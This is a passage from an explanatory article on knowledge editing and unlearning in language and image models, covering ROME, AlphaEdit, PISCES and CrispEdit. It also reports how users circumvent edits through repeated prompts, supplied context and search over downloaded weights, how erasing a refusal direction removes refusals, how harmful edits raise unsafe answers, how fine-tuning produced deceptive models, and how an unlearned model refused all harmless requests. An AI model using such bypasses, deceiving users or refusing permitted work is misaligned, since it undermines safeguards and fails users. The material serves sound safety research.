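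In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered text about hazardous biology. They then asked 1,000 questions on the subject, with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well, as did a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models had never learned most of the material, so they are close to the ideal case that Shumailov and colleagues had in mind.

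Some models in the same study, however, had also been through circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. These models resisted answering even when the prompt included passages containing the answer. Changing the weights can therefore limit how a model uses information it receives, as well as what it can recall. The protection failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined the passages with further training, but a user who can only write prompts can't train the model.

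Unlearning can accidentally impair a model's ability to use facts supplied in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned about invented authors, then asked about those authors with the relevant facts in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the method, and the results on Qwen3-8B were similar. After unlearning with RMU, the model answered one such question with a meaningless repeated syllable. Gradient ascent produced strings of the letter "n".

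This suggests another explanation for the Yi-6B result. The researchers had used gradient ascent there too, so restoring the material through context may have failed because the model could no longer write sensibly about the subject. That would still block a user, but it would be weak evidence that the model had lost the knowledge.

Peng and colleagues regard the loss as a defect because a company, for example, may have to erase a customer's records from a model's weights but still want the model to read those records when the customer supplies them. They add a training term that rewards the model for answering as the original model did when the facts are in the prompt. With this term, RMU's score on questions with supplied facts rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the three methods they modified, recall without the supplied facts changed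 by only a few percentage points on average.

Developers thus have some choice over whether an edit blocks only recall or also the use of supplied text. Blocking both is hard. Circuit breaking worked on passages that openly discussed the hazardous subject, but an edit that reacts to recognisable hazardous text could miss descriptions built from permitted words, like those in the tiger argument.

How much the loophole matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find a hazardous passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It adds more if the user has the passage but lacks the expertise to understand or apply it. The loophole doesn't matter for some other edits, such as those that remove private addresses, because a user who pastes in an address already knows it.

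### Which inputs get through

Edits work best when a user asks for the target in roughly the way the developer expected, or tries to cancel the safeguard by changing the instructions. They can also hold against new phrasings and other languages, but a developer has to test this for each model. Narrower terms, long conversations, pictures and explanations supplied in the prompt can all get past an edit without any change to the weights, and some of these will come up in normal use.

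Repeated attempts also help the user. If an ordinary prompt brings back an erased object 4.4% of the time, as with UCE, and each attempt has the same independent chance, 50 attempts give about an 89% chance of at least one success. A company that hosts the model can notice repeated attempts, limit them, or add a filter for prompts that succeed. Someone running a downloaded copy can try as often as they like and use the weights to search for better inputs. For most of the methods tested, that person can circumvent the edit without changing any weights.

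## How does an edit work, and why does it spill over?

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an edit meant for one fact can also change answers about others. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, shows how this happens clearly because a single formula describes the whole edit.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Before editing anything, Meng and colleagues looked for the activations that matter most when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran the model on 1,000 factual prompts, then again with random noise added to the subject's name. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one activation at a time to its original value. This procedure, called causal tracing, shows which activations carry enough information to restore the right answer.

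Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. The feed-forward steps accounted for most of the effect at that token. Restoring ten layers of their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

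### Rewriting the fact

A feed-forward step uses two matrices in turn. The first turns the incoming activations into a longer list of numbers, k. The second, W, turns k into the step's output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle, they change W so that the same key gives a different value:

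1. They run the model on the words "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, record the key at the last token, and average the results to get k*.
2. They search for an output, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", which helps preserve its general idea of what the Space Needle is.
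3. They calculate new weights that turn k* into v*.

The third step uses this formula:

Ŵ = W + r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where r = v* − Wk*

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and r is the desired change in the output. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column r by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that row. This is called a rank-one matrix, which is where Rank-One Model Editing gets its name.

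The covariance matrix C summarises the keys the model uses in general. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text as C = KKᵀ, where each column of K is one key. Many changes to W would map k* to v*. The formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

The disturbance is as small as possible on that sample, but it is rarely zero. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by

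r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction measures how much k overlaps with k*. If it is 0.5, k receives half the change intended for the Space Needle. The change is always a multiple of r, so the model's answer to a prompt about something else can also shift towards Paris.

Some spillover is necessary. The key for the Space Needle varies a little with the preceding text, so the edit works in a new sentence only because a slightly different key still receives most of r. An editor wants this to happen for other mentions of the Space Needle but not for other Seattle landmarks, and the formula calculates how much of r each key receives using only the numbers in the keys.

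### An example with two numbers

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes ROME in this simplified form. If the Space Needle's key is k* = (1, 0), the edit adds r times the row (1, 0) to W.

Suppose a related landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8). It receives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 of r. A third key, (0, 1), has no overlap with k* and receives nothing.

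Suppose the editor wants to protect the related landmark completely. The new row must give 1 for the key (1, 0), so it has the form (1, b). It must also give 0 for (0.6, 0.8), so 0.6 + 0.8b = 0 and b = −0.75. The update becomes r times (1, −0.75). The output for the related landmark no longer changes, but the output for the third key, which the original edit left alone, now shifts by −0.75r. The update is also 1.25 times as large as the original one.

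ROME's covariance matrix, C, gives partial protection. Setting C to the identity is equivalent to using a text sample that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contains the related key nine times, the formula gives that key close to full protection.

| Update | Target (1, 0) | Related key (0.6, 0.8) | Third key (0, 1) | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection: r(1, 0) | r | 0.6r | 0 | 1 |
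| Related key nine times in the sample: r(1, −0.64) | r | 0.09r | −0.64r | 1.19 |
| Related key fully protected: r(1, −0.75) | r | 0 | −0.75r | 1.25 |

If the third key were also protected, b would have to be both −0.75 and 0, so no edit would be possible. Protection therefore covers only the listed keys and combinations of them, and each independent key added to the list further limits the possible edits.

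### Protecting a long list of facts

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies full protection to real language models. Earlier methods balanced error on the new facts against error on the facts to preserve. AlphaEdit restricts the update to the null space of the protected keys, meaning the directions in which those keys have no component. A direction is a particular mix of the numbers in a key, such as (1, −0.75).

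If K₀ holds the protected keys and Δ is a proposed change to W, AlphaEdit multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then gives the same outputs as the original for every protected key:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the example, P turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). Scaling this up until the target receives all of r gives (1, −0.75), the same row as before. Fang and colleagues also penalise large updates, so an edit may make less than the full change. When they edit a model repeatedly, they add another penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

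The method builds the list by recording the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. Each key has far fewer than 100,000 entries, so the listed keys together tend to use every direction at least slightly, which would leave no null space. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the listed keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes room for edits, but an edit can still slightly change the output for a protected key that uses one of these directions.

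Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main results on the original models, though its protection weakened at around 5,000 edits. They point out that the guarantee covers a fixed sample of knowledge and depends on the method identifying the right key for each fact. Some newer models break other assumptions. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward step before passing it on, so adding r at the edited matrix may not add r to what later layers receive. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this is why AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one for only 45% of test facts on that model, compared with about 99% on the models Fang and colleagues had used.

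### Features that share directions

Longer keys would help only up to a point. If each key is two numbers, at most two keys can avoid overlapping. Keys with several thousand numbers raise that limit to several thousand, but a language model stores many more facts than that, so some of their keys have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows mathematically that each edit adds an interference term to the outputs for other facts, and that over repeated edits, enough interference makes the model forget them. The term would vanish if the model represented different pieces of knowledge at right angles, like (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an editor could change one fact without affecting any other. When representations overlap, lossless editing is not possible in general, however carefully someone chooses the update.

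The list also has to represent everything worth keeping. Wikipedia facts are a reasonable sample of general knowledge, but a model also does arithmetic, follows instructions and refuses some requests. AlphaEdit protects these abilities only where they use the same directions as the sampled facts.

### Facts in more than one place

An editor who knew exactly where a model stored a fact might avoid disturbing anything else. Causal tracing seemed to find that location, and Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best, on average, in roughly the layers where tracing effects were strongest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match held for individual facts.

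The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could already recall. For each fact, they traced where the model recalled it and used ROME to rewrite it separately at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the facts with the strongest tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits within layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their changes, worked even though tracing located many of the facts in other layers.

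ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. This weakens the result somewhat, but Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also tested other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location should be especially useful. Across all tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. The tests covered short English prompts about simple facts, and larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

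Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough change to one layer's output can outweigh what earlier or later layers add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Later work mostly supports their caution. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention steps. An established method had identified 16 heads as where the model represents truthfulness. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible intervention for each set, random sets of 16 often did just as well. They then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time.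 For five of them, none of which had stood out in the original search, intervening on that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning across the model.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for models that fill in missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one such model, LLaDA, tracing strength and editing success followed nearly the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, edits kept working well beyond the layers that tracing highlighted, and the correlation was only 0.33. Both correlations come from comparing whole layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the high correlation doesn't show whether tracing can guide the editing of a particular fact.

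A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor found and replaced the stored fact. The old version may remain elsewhere in the weights and influence the answer to a differently worded question. Meng and colleagues themselves found one form of this in GPT-2 XL, which stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

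Later computation may also counteract an edit. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The edits could make it produce the right next word, but its reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. We would expect this if the old fact survived in other weights, though they did not trace where it came from.

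### Why a small change can have large effects

The two-number example shows which inputs an edit affects. The size of the effect also depends on the model's usual activations. Ren and colleagues argue that activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so even a small change can be large compared with the normal variation in its direction.

Suppose activations typically have a size of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An edit that shifts both by 0.1 changes the first by 1% of its usual size and the second by ten times its usual size. Ren and colleagues express this as a ratio:

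R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Here k numbers the directions, and c_k is the part of the edit's change that lies in direction k. They measure normal activity on n sample inputs. The singular value σ_k describes the total variation in direction k, so σ_k/√n is the typical size of the activity in that direction. A ratio above 1 means the change is larger than the model's usual activity there. Their theorem, that equal changes produce larger ratios where σ_k is smaller, follows directly from the definition of the ratio.

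To connect the formula to real edits, they make three assumptions:

- The model's activations vary very unevenly, with some directions almost unused. They call this dimensional collapse.
- A single edit is small enough for a straight-line approximation to describe its effect on the layer's output.
- The main directions of variation stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

Their measurements support the first assumption, though "collapse" is a strong word for most of the layers. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 75 million times the smallest. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has only about seven digits of precision, too few for that range, so rounding may affect the smallest values. In five of the seven layers they list, the activations still effectively used 76–80% of the available dimensions, compared with 50% in layer 30 and 25% in layer 31.

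After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest ratios in layer 30 were in the directions with the smallest singular values, as the theory predicts. A single edit could often push the ratio above 1 in many directions. In the worst case Ren and colleagues describe, successive edits all push the same way and the distortion grows in proportion to their number. This relies on their third assumption, which becomes less realistic as edits accumulate. They found that the least-used directions themselves shift quickly during repeated editing, which could make the damage worse than the simple calculation suggests.

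A large ratio doesn't show that the model will give worse answers, because later layers may make little use of a direction that normally carries almost no signal. Ren and colleagues looked for a link by comparing the ratios with performance as they made more edits. Higher ratios went with less reliable edits for MEMIT (a correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit, none of the four performance measures correlated with the ratios to a statistically significant degree. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because distortion and damage could both grow with the number of edits without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

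If the theory is right, AlphaEdit's protection addresses only part of the problem. Its projection controls which keys trigger a change in the layer's output, but the amplification depends on the direction of that change. A key outside the protected list could still trigger a small change in a direction to which the model is sensitive.

### Editing features instead of facts

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce spillover by separating the concepts that share a model's weights before changing anything. They point out that erasing the concept of uranium with a fact-editing method would require listing every relation in which the model knows about uranium, while their method, PISCES, looks for the concept itself.

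A feed-forward step outputs Wk, the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one number from the key k. Deleting whole columns to remove a concept would damage other concepts, because a column often contributes to several unrelated ones. It would also miss part of the target, which may be spread over many columns.

PISCES separates these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as baseball. Other researchers had already trained autoencoders on the outputs of feed-forward steps. Since those outputs are sums of the columns, Gur-Arieh and colleagues could apply the same autoencoders to the columns themselves. An edit has four steps:

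1. A program works out which words each feature makes more or less likely and selects those connected with the concept. The researchers then check the selection by hand.
2. The program finds the columns of W that contain these features most strongly.
3. In each of those columns, it sets the selected features to a negative value and leaves the others as they were.
4. It rebuilds the columns from their features and puts them back into the model.

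Setting a feature to zero would only remove the concept from those columns. A negative value pushes the model away from the concept, much as Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method does in image generators. This may help counter traces of the concept elsewhere in the weights, but it also means that PISCES partly suppresses knowledge rather than only removing it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and golf. They compared it with two fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM, and with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, trying 100 settings of each method for every concept and model. The table gives results for PISCES and the two fine-tuning methods as percentages of each model's original accuracy. Related subjects are topics close to the target, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter.

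| Model and method | Erased concept | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 |

PISCES had the best combination of erasure and precision on both models. It was far ahead of ELM on related subjects, but its lead over RMU on Llama was well within the margin of error. Even in the best result, the model lost about an eighth of its accuracy on related subjects.

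PISCES also left much of the knowledge recoverable. Retraining the edited models on text about the concept, with the answers to the test questions left out, brought accuracy back to 51.5% of its original level on Gemma and 65.4% on Llama. After RMU, accuracy returned to 79.4% and 93.2%, so editing by feature did make the erasure harder to reverse.

The results depended on how well the autoencoder had separated the concept. PISCES worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium, which lacked them. Across the eleven concepts on Gemma, erasure was more complete when the selected features closely matched the target, and editing more features tended to do more harm to general knowledge. Because the autoencoder introduces a small error each time it rebuilds a column, PISCES changes only the columns where the concept is strongest. It also doesn't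 edit the attention layers, although they may store some of the knowledge too.

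## How large are the side effects, and can they be controlled?

Published side effects range from almost none to a model that can no longer answer any question correctly. Much of the difference comes from the editing method and the number of edits, but some of it depends on what the researchers tested. A developer who finds no damage in one kind of behaviour may have missed damage in another that they didn't test.

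### How researchers score an edit

Researchers often give an edited model four scores. The table shows what each would measure after an edit that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris.

| Score | What the tester asks | Example | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The question used for the edit | Which city is the Space Needle in? | Paris |
| Generalisation | The same question, reworded | Where would I go to visit the Space Needle? | Paris |
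| Locality | Something the edit should not affect | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | The same as before |
| Portability | Something that follows from the new fact | Which country is the Space Needle in? | France |

Locality is the usual measure of side effects, but it can miss a lot. In ZsRE, a common set of test questions, each edit comes with a locality question on an unrelated subject. We would expect the least damage on these questions, since an edit's side effects are greatest on inputs that resemble its target. CounterFact, another common set, is more demanding because it asks about subjects related to the edited one.

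The number of questions matters too. Suppose a developer asks an edited model 100 locality questions and no answer changes. The edit could still affect about 3% of similar questions, because an edit with that failure rate would leave all 100 answers unchanged about one time in twenty. The test therefore gives a rough upper limit on the share of similar questions affected, but no limit for behaviour that the questions leave out, such as arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests. Side effects there are unmeasured and could be small or large.

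### Success under realistic questioning

Many evaluations make edits look more successful than a user would find them because they use teacher forcing. The tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts each next piece. If the new answer is "Paris, France", the tester gives the model "Paris" before scoring it on "France". With a user, the model has to produce the whole answer without this help and then stop.

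Yang and colleagues, who built a test set called QAEdit, criticised this practice in 2025. Ren and colleagues cite that work as a reason to let edited models write their own answers. They used a second language model to judge whether each answer matched the intended one, and it agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

Under these conditions, single ROME edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 80% of the time, and single AlphaEdit edits 83%. Earlier studies had reported near-perfect results for single edits. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before answering, the success rates were 36% and 43%.

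Results can differ between studies by much more than this. *SAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 95.3% for AlphaEdit and 95.7% for MEMIT after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, counting an edit as successful if the new answer was the model's most probable one. Ren and colleagues measured 74% for AlphaEdit and 0% for MEMIT after the same number of ZsRE edits to the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

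Scoring alone can't explain the MEMIT result. The model Wang and colleagues edited still got 61% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so it was working. The other team's model no longer gave any correct answers. Differences between the two models, or in how the teams applied the edits, must account for much of the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a published result will hold for a slightly different model and procedure.

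### Facts that should change together

An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also change the model's answer about which country it is in to France. If the model still places it in the United States, its answers contradict each other. Cohen and colleagues called these knock-on changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), and later studies have used their test data.

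Portability scores measure how well an edit carries over to related facts. Ren and colleagues tested this with questions covering alternative names, causal relationships and reversed relations. After single ROME edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 71% of reworded questions correctly but only 9% of portability questions. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 51% and 10%. The unedited model scored about 4% on portability, so the edits rarely carried over to related facts.

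The model did better when the researchers left its weights alone and used SCR, a retrieval method that finds the relevant new facts and puts them in the prompt. It answered 46% of the portability questions correctly with SCR, compared with 9% after the full set of AlphaEdit edits. Retrieval usually makes each answer slower, and someone who runs the model can switch it off, but it is a better way to keep a model's facts up to date and consistent.

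### Ability lost as edits accumulate

In early work on editing, researchers often changed one fact, tested the model and then restored the original weights. A company that uses editing to keep a model current would leave each edit in place and add more. Gu and colleagues warned about the side effects in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024). The same year, Gupta and colleagues described how edited models forget gradually at first and then collapse.

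Ren and colleagues found both patterns. The table shows the percentage of edited facts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still give after successive edits from ZsRE.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 83 |
| 20 | 43 | 73 | 83 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 83 |
| 200 | 0 | 73 | 84 |
| 500 | 2 | 71 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

By the end, the models edited with ROME and MEMIT also scored zero on locality, so they had lost much more than their edits. With MEMIT, the locality score was 11% after 500 edits, not far below the unedited model's 14%, but it was zero after 1,000. Testing the model after its first few hundred edits would not have shown that the next few hundred would ruin it.

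Reasoning ability can disappear even sooner. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing. After ten ROME edits unrelated to mathematics it averaged 50.7%, and after 100 it solved none of the problems. Gu and colleagues had proposed a remedy called RECT, which limits how much each edit changes the weights, but 100 RECT edits, also unrelated to mathematics, still reduced the average almost to zero.

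### Refusals after factual edits

General exams don't test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues measured this by asking edited models malicious questions and counting the unsafe answers. They compared their own method, SAME, with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and NSE, a related method for making many edits in sequence.

They also tested what happens when some of the edits are harmful. For these, they edited the model to answer malicious questions willingly, for example with "Yes" to "Are you a racist?". The table gives the percentage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers that were unsafe, which was 12.3% before any editing.

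| Edits | MEMIT | NSE | AlphaEdit | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 harmless facts | 14.9 | 16.4 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,000, of which 5% harmful | 25.9 | 28.7 | 45.0 | 21.1 |
| 1,000, of which 50% harmful | 55.4 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 43.7 |

Harmless edits did fairly little damage, at least on the models and questions tested, and the increase was uneven. AlphaEdit's rate reached 21.0% after 2,000 edits before falling to 17.9%. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 3,500 MEMIT edits raised the rate only from 9.7% to 10.7%.

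Harmful edits had a much larger effect. When about 50 of 1,000 edits were harmful, the rate of unsafe answers with AlphaEdit more than tripled. Making such edits on purpose would be an attack, but a developer who accepts corrections from users or an outside database could make them without noticing.

A model can give fewer unsafe answers without becoming safer. When Wang and colleagues raised the harmful share from 20% to 50% for AlphaEdit on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 53.6% to 31.0%, but the model's MMLU score also fell, from 41% to 35%. They attribute the apparent improvement to the damaged model giving vague replies that the safety classifier marked as safe.

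SAME reduces the harm in two ways. It adds refusals to the protected knowledge, using activations recorded while the original model refused malicious questions. It also calculates the direction in which activations move when the model refuses a question instead of answering it, and pushes each edit that way. With harmless edits, SAME kept the rate of unsafe answers close to the original. With harmful edits, it helped much less on Llama than on Qwen, where the rate stayed at 16.7% even when half the edits were harmful. Wang and colleagues also warn that SAME may not stop false facts that look harmless, such as wrong medical information.

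### Unlearning that changes unrelated behaviour

Unlearning can change a model's general behaviour even when the usual tests look good. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. These methods fine-tune a model so that hazardous text produces the wrong activations at a chosen layer. In one version, training minimises

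‖h_θ(x) − (h_θ*(x) + c v)‖²

for each hazardous text x. Here h_θ*(x) is the original model's activation, h_θ(x) is the activation in the model under training, v is a fixed direction and c sets how far to push. A second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

RMU uses a random direction for v. Dang and colleagues instead tested directions that already had a meaning inside the model, such as those associated with refusal or positive sentiment. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages.

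| Model | Hazardous questions right | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| Unlearned with a random direction | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8 |
| Unlearned with the refusal direction | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The last model did well on the first two scores, losing much of its hazardous knowledge but just over one point on MMLU. However, it refused every harmless request in the test. The second term of the training rule had protected activations on Wikipedia text, which contains few requests of the kind people make to an assistant.

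A related procedure, which erases the refusal direction from the activations on hazardous text, cut the model's refusal of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. It also reduced hazardous knowledge, but it hurt the MMLU score more, lowering it to 55.1%.

These were deliberate demonstrations, and random directions usually changed behaviour far less. Dang and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If v is a random direction among d dimensions and w is the direction of some concept, both of length 1, their overlap is at most ε with probability

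P(|v · w| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

An overlap of 1 would mean the two directions are the same, and an overlap of 0 would mean they are at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of an overlap below 0.05 is at least 98.8%. But this figure applies to one concept at a time, and a model represents many. A small overlap also doesn't rule out other kinds of damage. In one test with a random direction, Mistral-7B had to label positive film reviews, and 93.2% of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". The unedited model made no such errors.

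Ordinary fine-tuning can also have broad unintended effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the resulting models gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. This experiment shows why testing only the edited subject and its close neighbours isn't enough, but it doesn't show how often small edits have this effect, because the training was much more extensive than a typical factual edit.

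### Neighbouring objects in image generators

Erasing a concept from an image generator tends to damage similar concepts most. Saha and colleagues measured this with their prompts about everyday objects. Before editing, Stable Diffusion 1.4 correctly drew the objects that erasure was meant to preserve about 92% of the time. After editing, it did so 65–68% of the time with UCE, the least damaging of the six methods, and 53–55% with SPM, the most damaging. These losses are larger than the 2023 tests of erasure suggested, partly because the prompts cover concepts close to the erased one. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the six methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

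The same edits often failed to fully erase their target. Some made almost no difference when the prompt named a member of the erased category. When asked for particular pieces of furniture, the unedited model drew furniture 97% of the time, and models edited to erase furniture still drew it 89–97% of the time. The edits worked best on small indoor objects, where the rate fell from 86% to 57–62%.

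A third side effect appears when a prompt names two objects. If someone erases couches and then asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, the model may leave out the couch and draw a blue plant. Saha and colleagues found the erased object's attribute on the other object in 52–62% of pictures, compared with 35–36% before editing. Maps of the model's attention suggest how this happens. After an edit erased benches, the word "wooden" influenced the part of the picture containing a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

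The unedited model's 35% shows that Stable Diffusion often mixes up attributes even without erasure, so erasure makes an existing fault worse. The benchmark covers only objects and simple, visible attributes, which automatic graders can recognise. It doesn't measure how erasing an artist's style or nudity affects other pictures.

Erasing an object's variants one at a time offers some improvement. Making 63 separate edits, for "red couch", "large couch" and so on, removed couches more completely than a single edit covering all the variants, which often left couches in the pictures. Anyone using this approach would need to check whether dozens of successive edits do more harm to chairs and beds.

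### Methods that do less damage

Barez and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that the older techniques ROME and MEMIT caused substantial side effects, but that recent approaches, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, "have largely reduced side effects".

AlphaEdit's results on reasoning are good evidence that side effects can be small, at least for the tests and number of edits tried. After 100 edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Ren and colleagues found that the model averaged 53.1% on the mathematics problems, almost the same as before. On a set of 198 very hard science questions, it got eight fewer right.

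AlphaEdit did worse on locality, which is measured with questions about other facts. After the full set of more than 1,000 ZsRE edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's locality score fell from 14.3% to 8.4%, a loss of about two-fifths. The unedited model's score was already low because only answers that matched the reference answer counted as correct. On a second set of facts, locality fell from 30.2% to 1.3%.

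In another test, the researchers added news events to a model, splitting each event into several facts. The unedited model answered 57% of the locality questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 41% after AlphaEdit added a single event and to 20% after it added the full set.

The results also depend on the model. Ren and colleagues could not get AlphaEdit to work on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B-Instruct. When Wang and colleagues used it to make 1,000 harmless CounterFact edits to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 61–68% for the other three methods. The model collapsed at 3,500 edits. AlphaEdit can preserve general ability through many edits, but developers would have to confirm this for each model and retest as they make more edits.

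CrispEdit takes a different approach to deciding which changes are safe. AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's output the same for every protected input. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, argue that this is stricter than necessary, because some changes in a layer's output make no difference to the model's answers. They state the goal directly as an optimisation problem:

minimise L_edit(θ), subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε

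L_edit is the model's error on the new facts, and L_cap is its error on a sample of tasks it should still do well. θ₀ denotes the original weights, d measures distance, and ε is the largest acceptable change.

Checking the whole sample at every step would be slow, so Ikram and colleagues approximate the distance as

½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ G (θ − θ₀)

The matrix G measures curvature, which is how sharply performance on the sample gets worse as the weights move in each direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, moving the weights by 0.1 worsens performance by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the first direction but only 0.00005 in the second. CrispEdit removes the high-curvature part of each training step, so the edit moves the weights mainly in low-curvature directions.

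Ikram and colleagues prove that, within a single layer, every change AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows is also harmless by their measure. The reverse isn't true, so CrispEdit has more room to make an edit work without harming the protected tasks. It can also edit several layers together. Developers can calculate the curvature once and reuse it, after which 3,000 edits take six minutes on one graphics processor.

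They tested the method on models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, letting the models write their own answers. Capability fell by less than 1% on average. For Llama, the benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, science questions, truthfulness and following instructions, which is a much broader check than testing a few unrelated facts.

CrispEdit's effect on general ability appears to be small, although an average loss below 1% can include a larger loss on one benchmark. The curvature calculation protects only abilities that the sample represents, and it is most accurate for small changes to the original weights. None of the five benchmarks measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

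## Does an edit survive ordinary later training?

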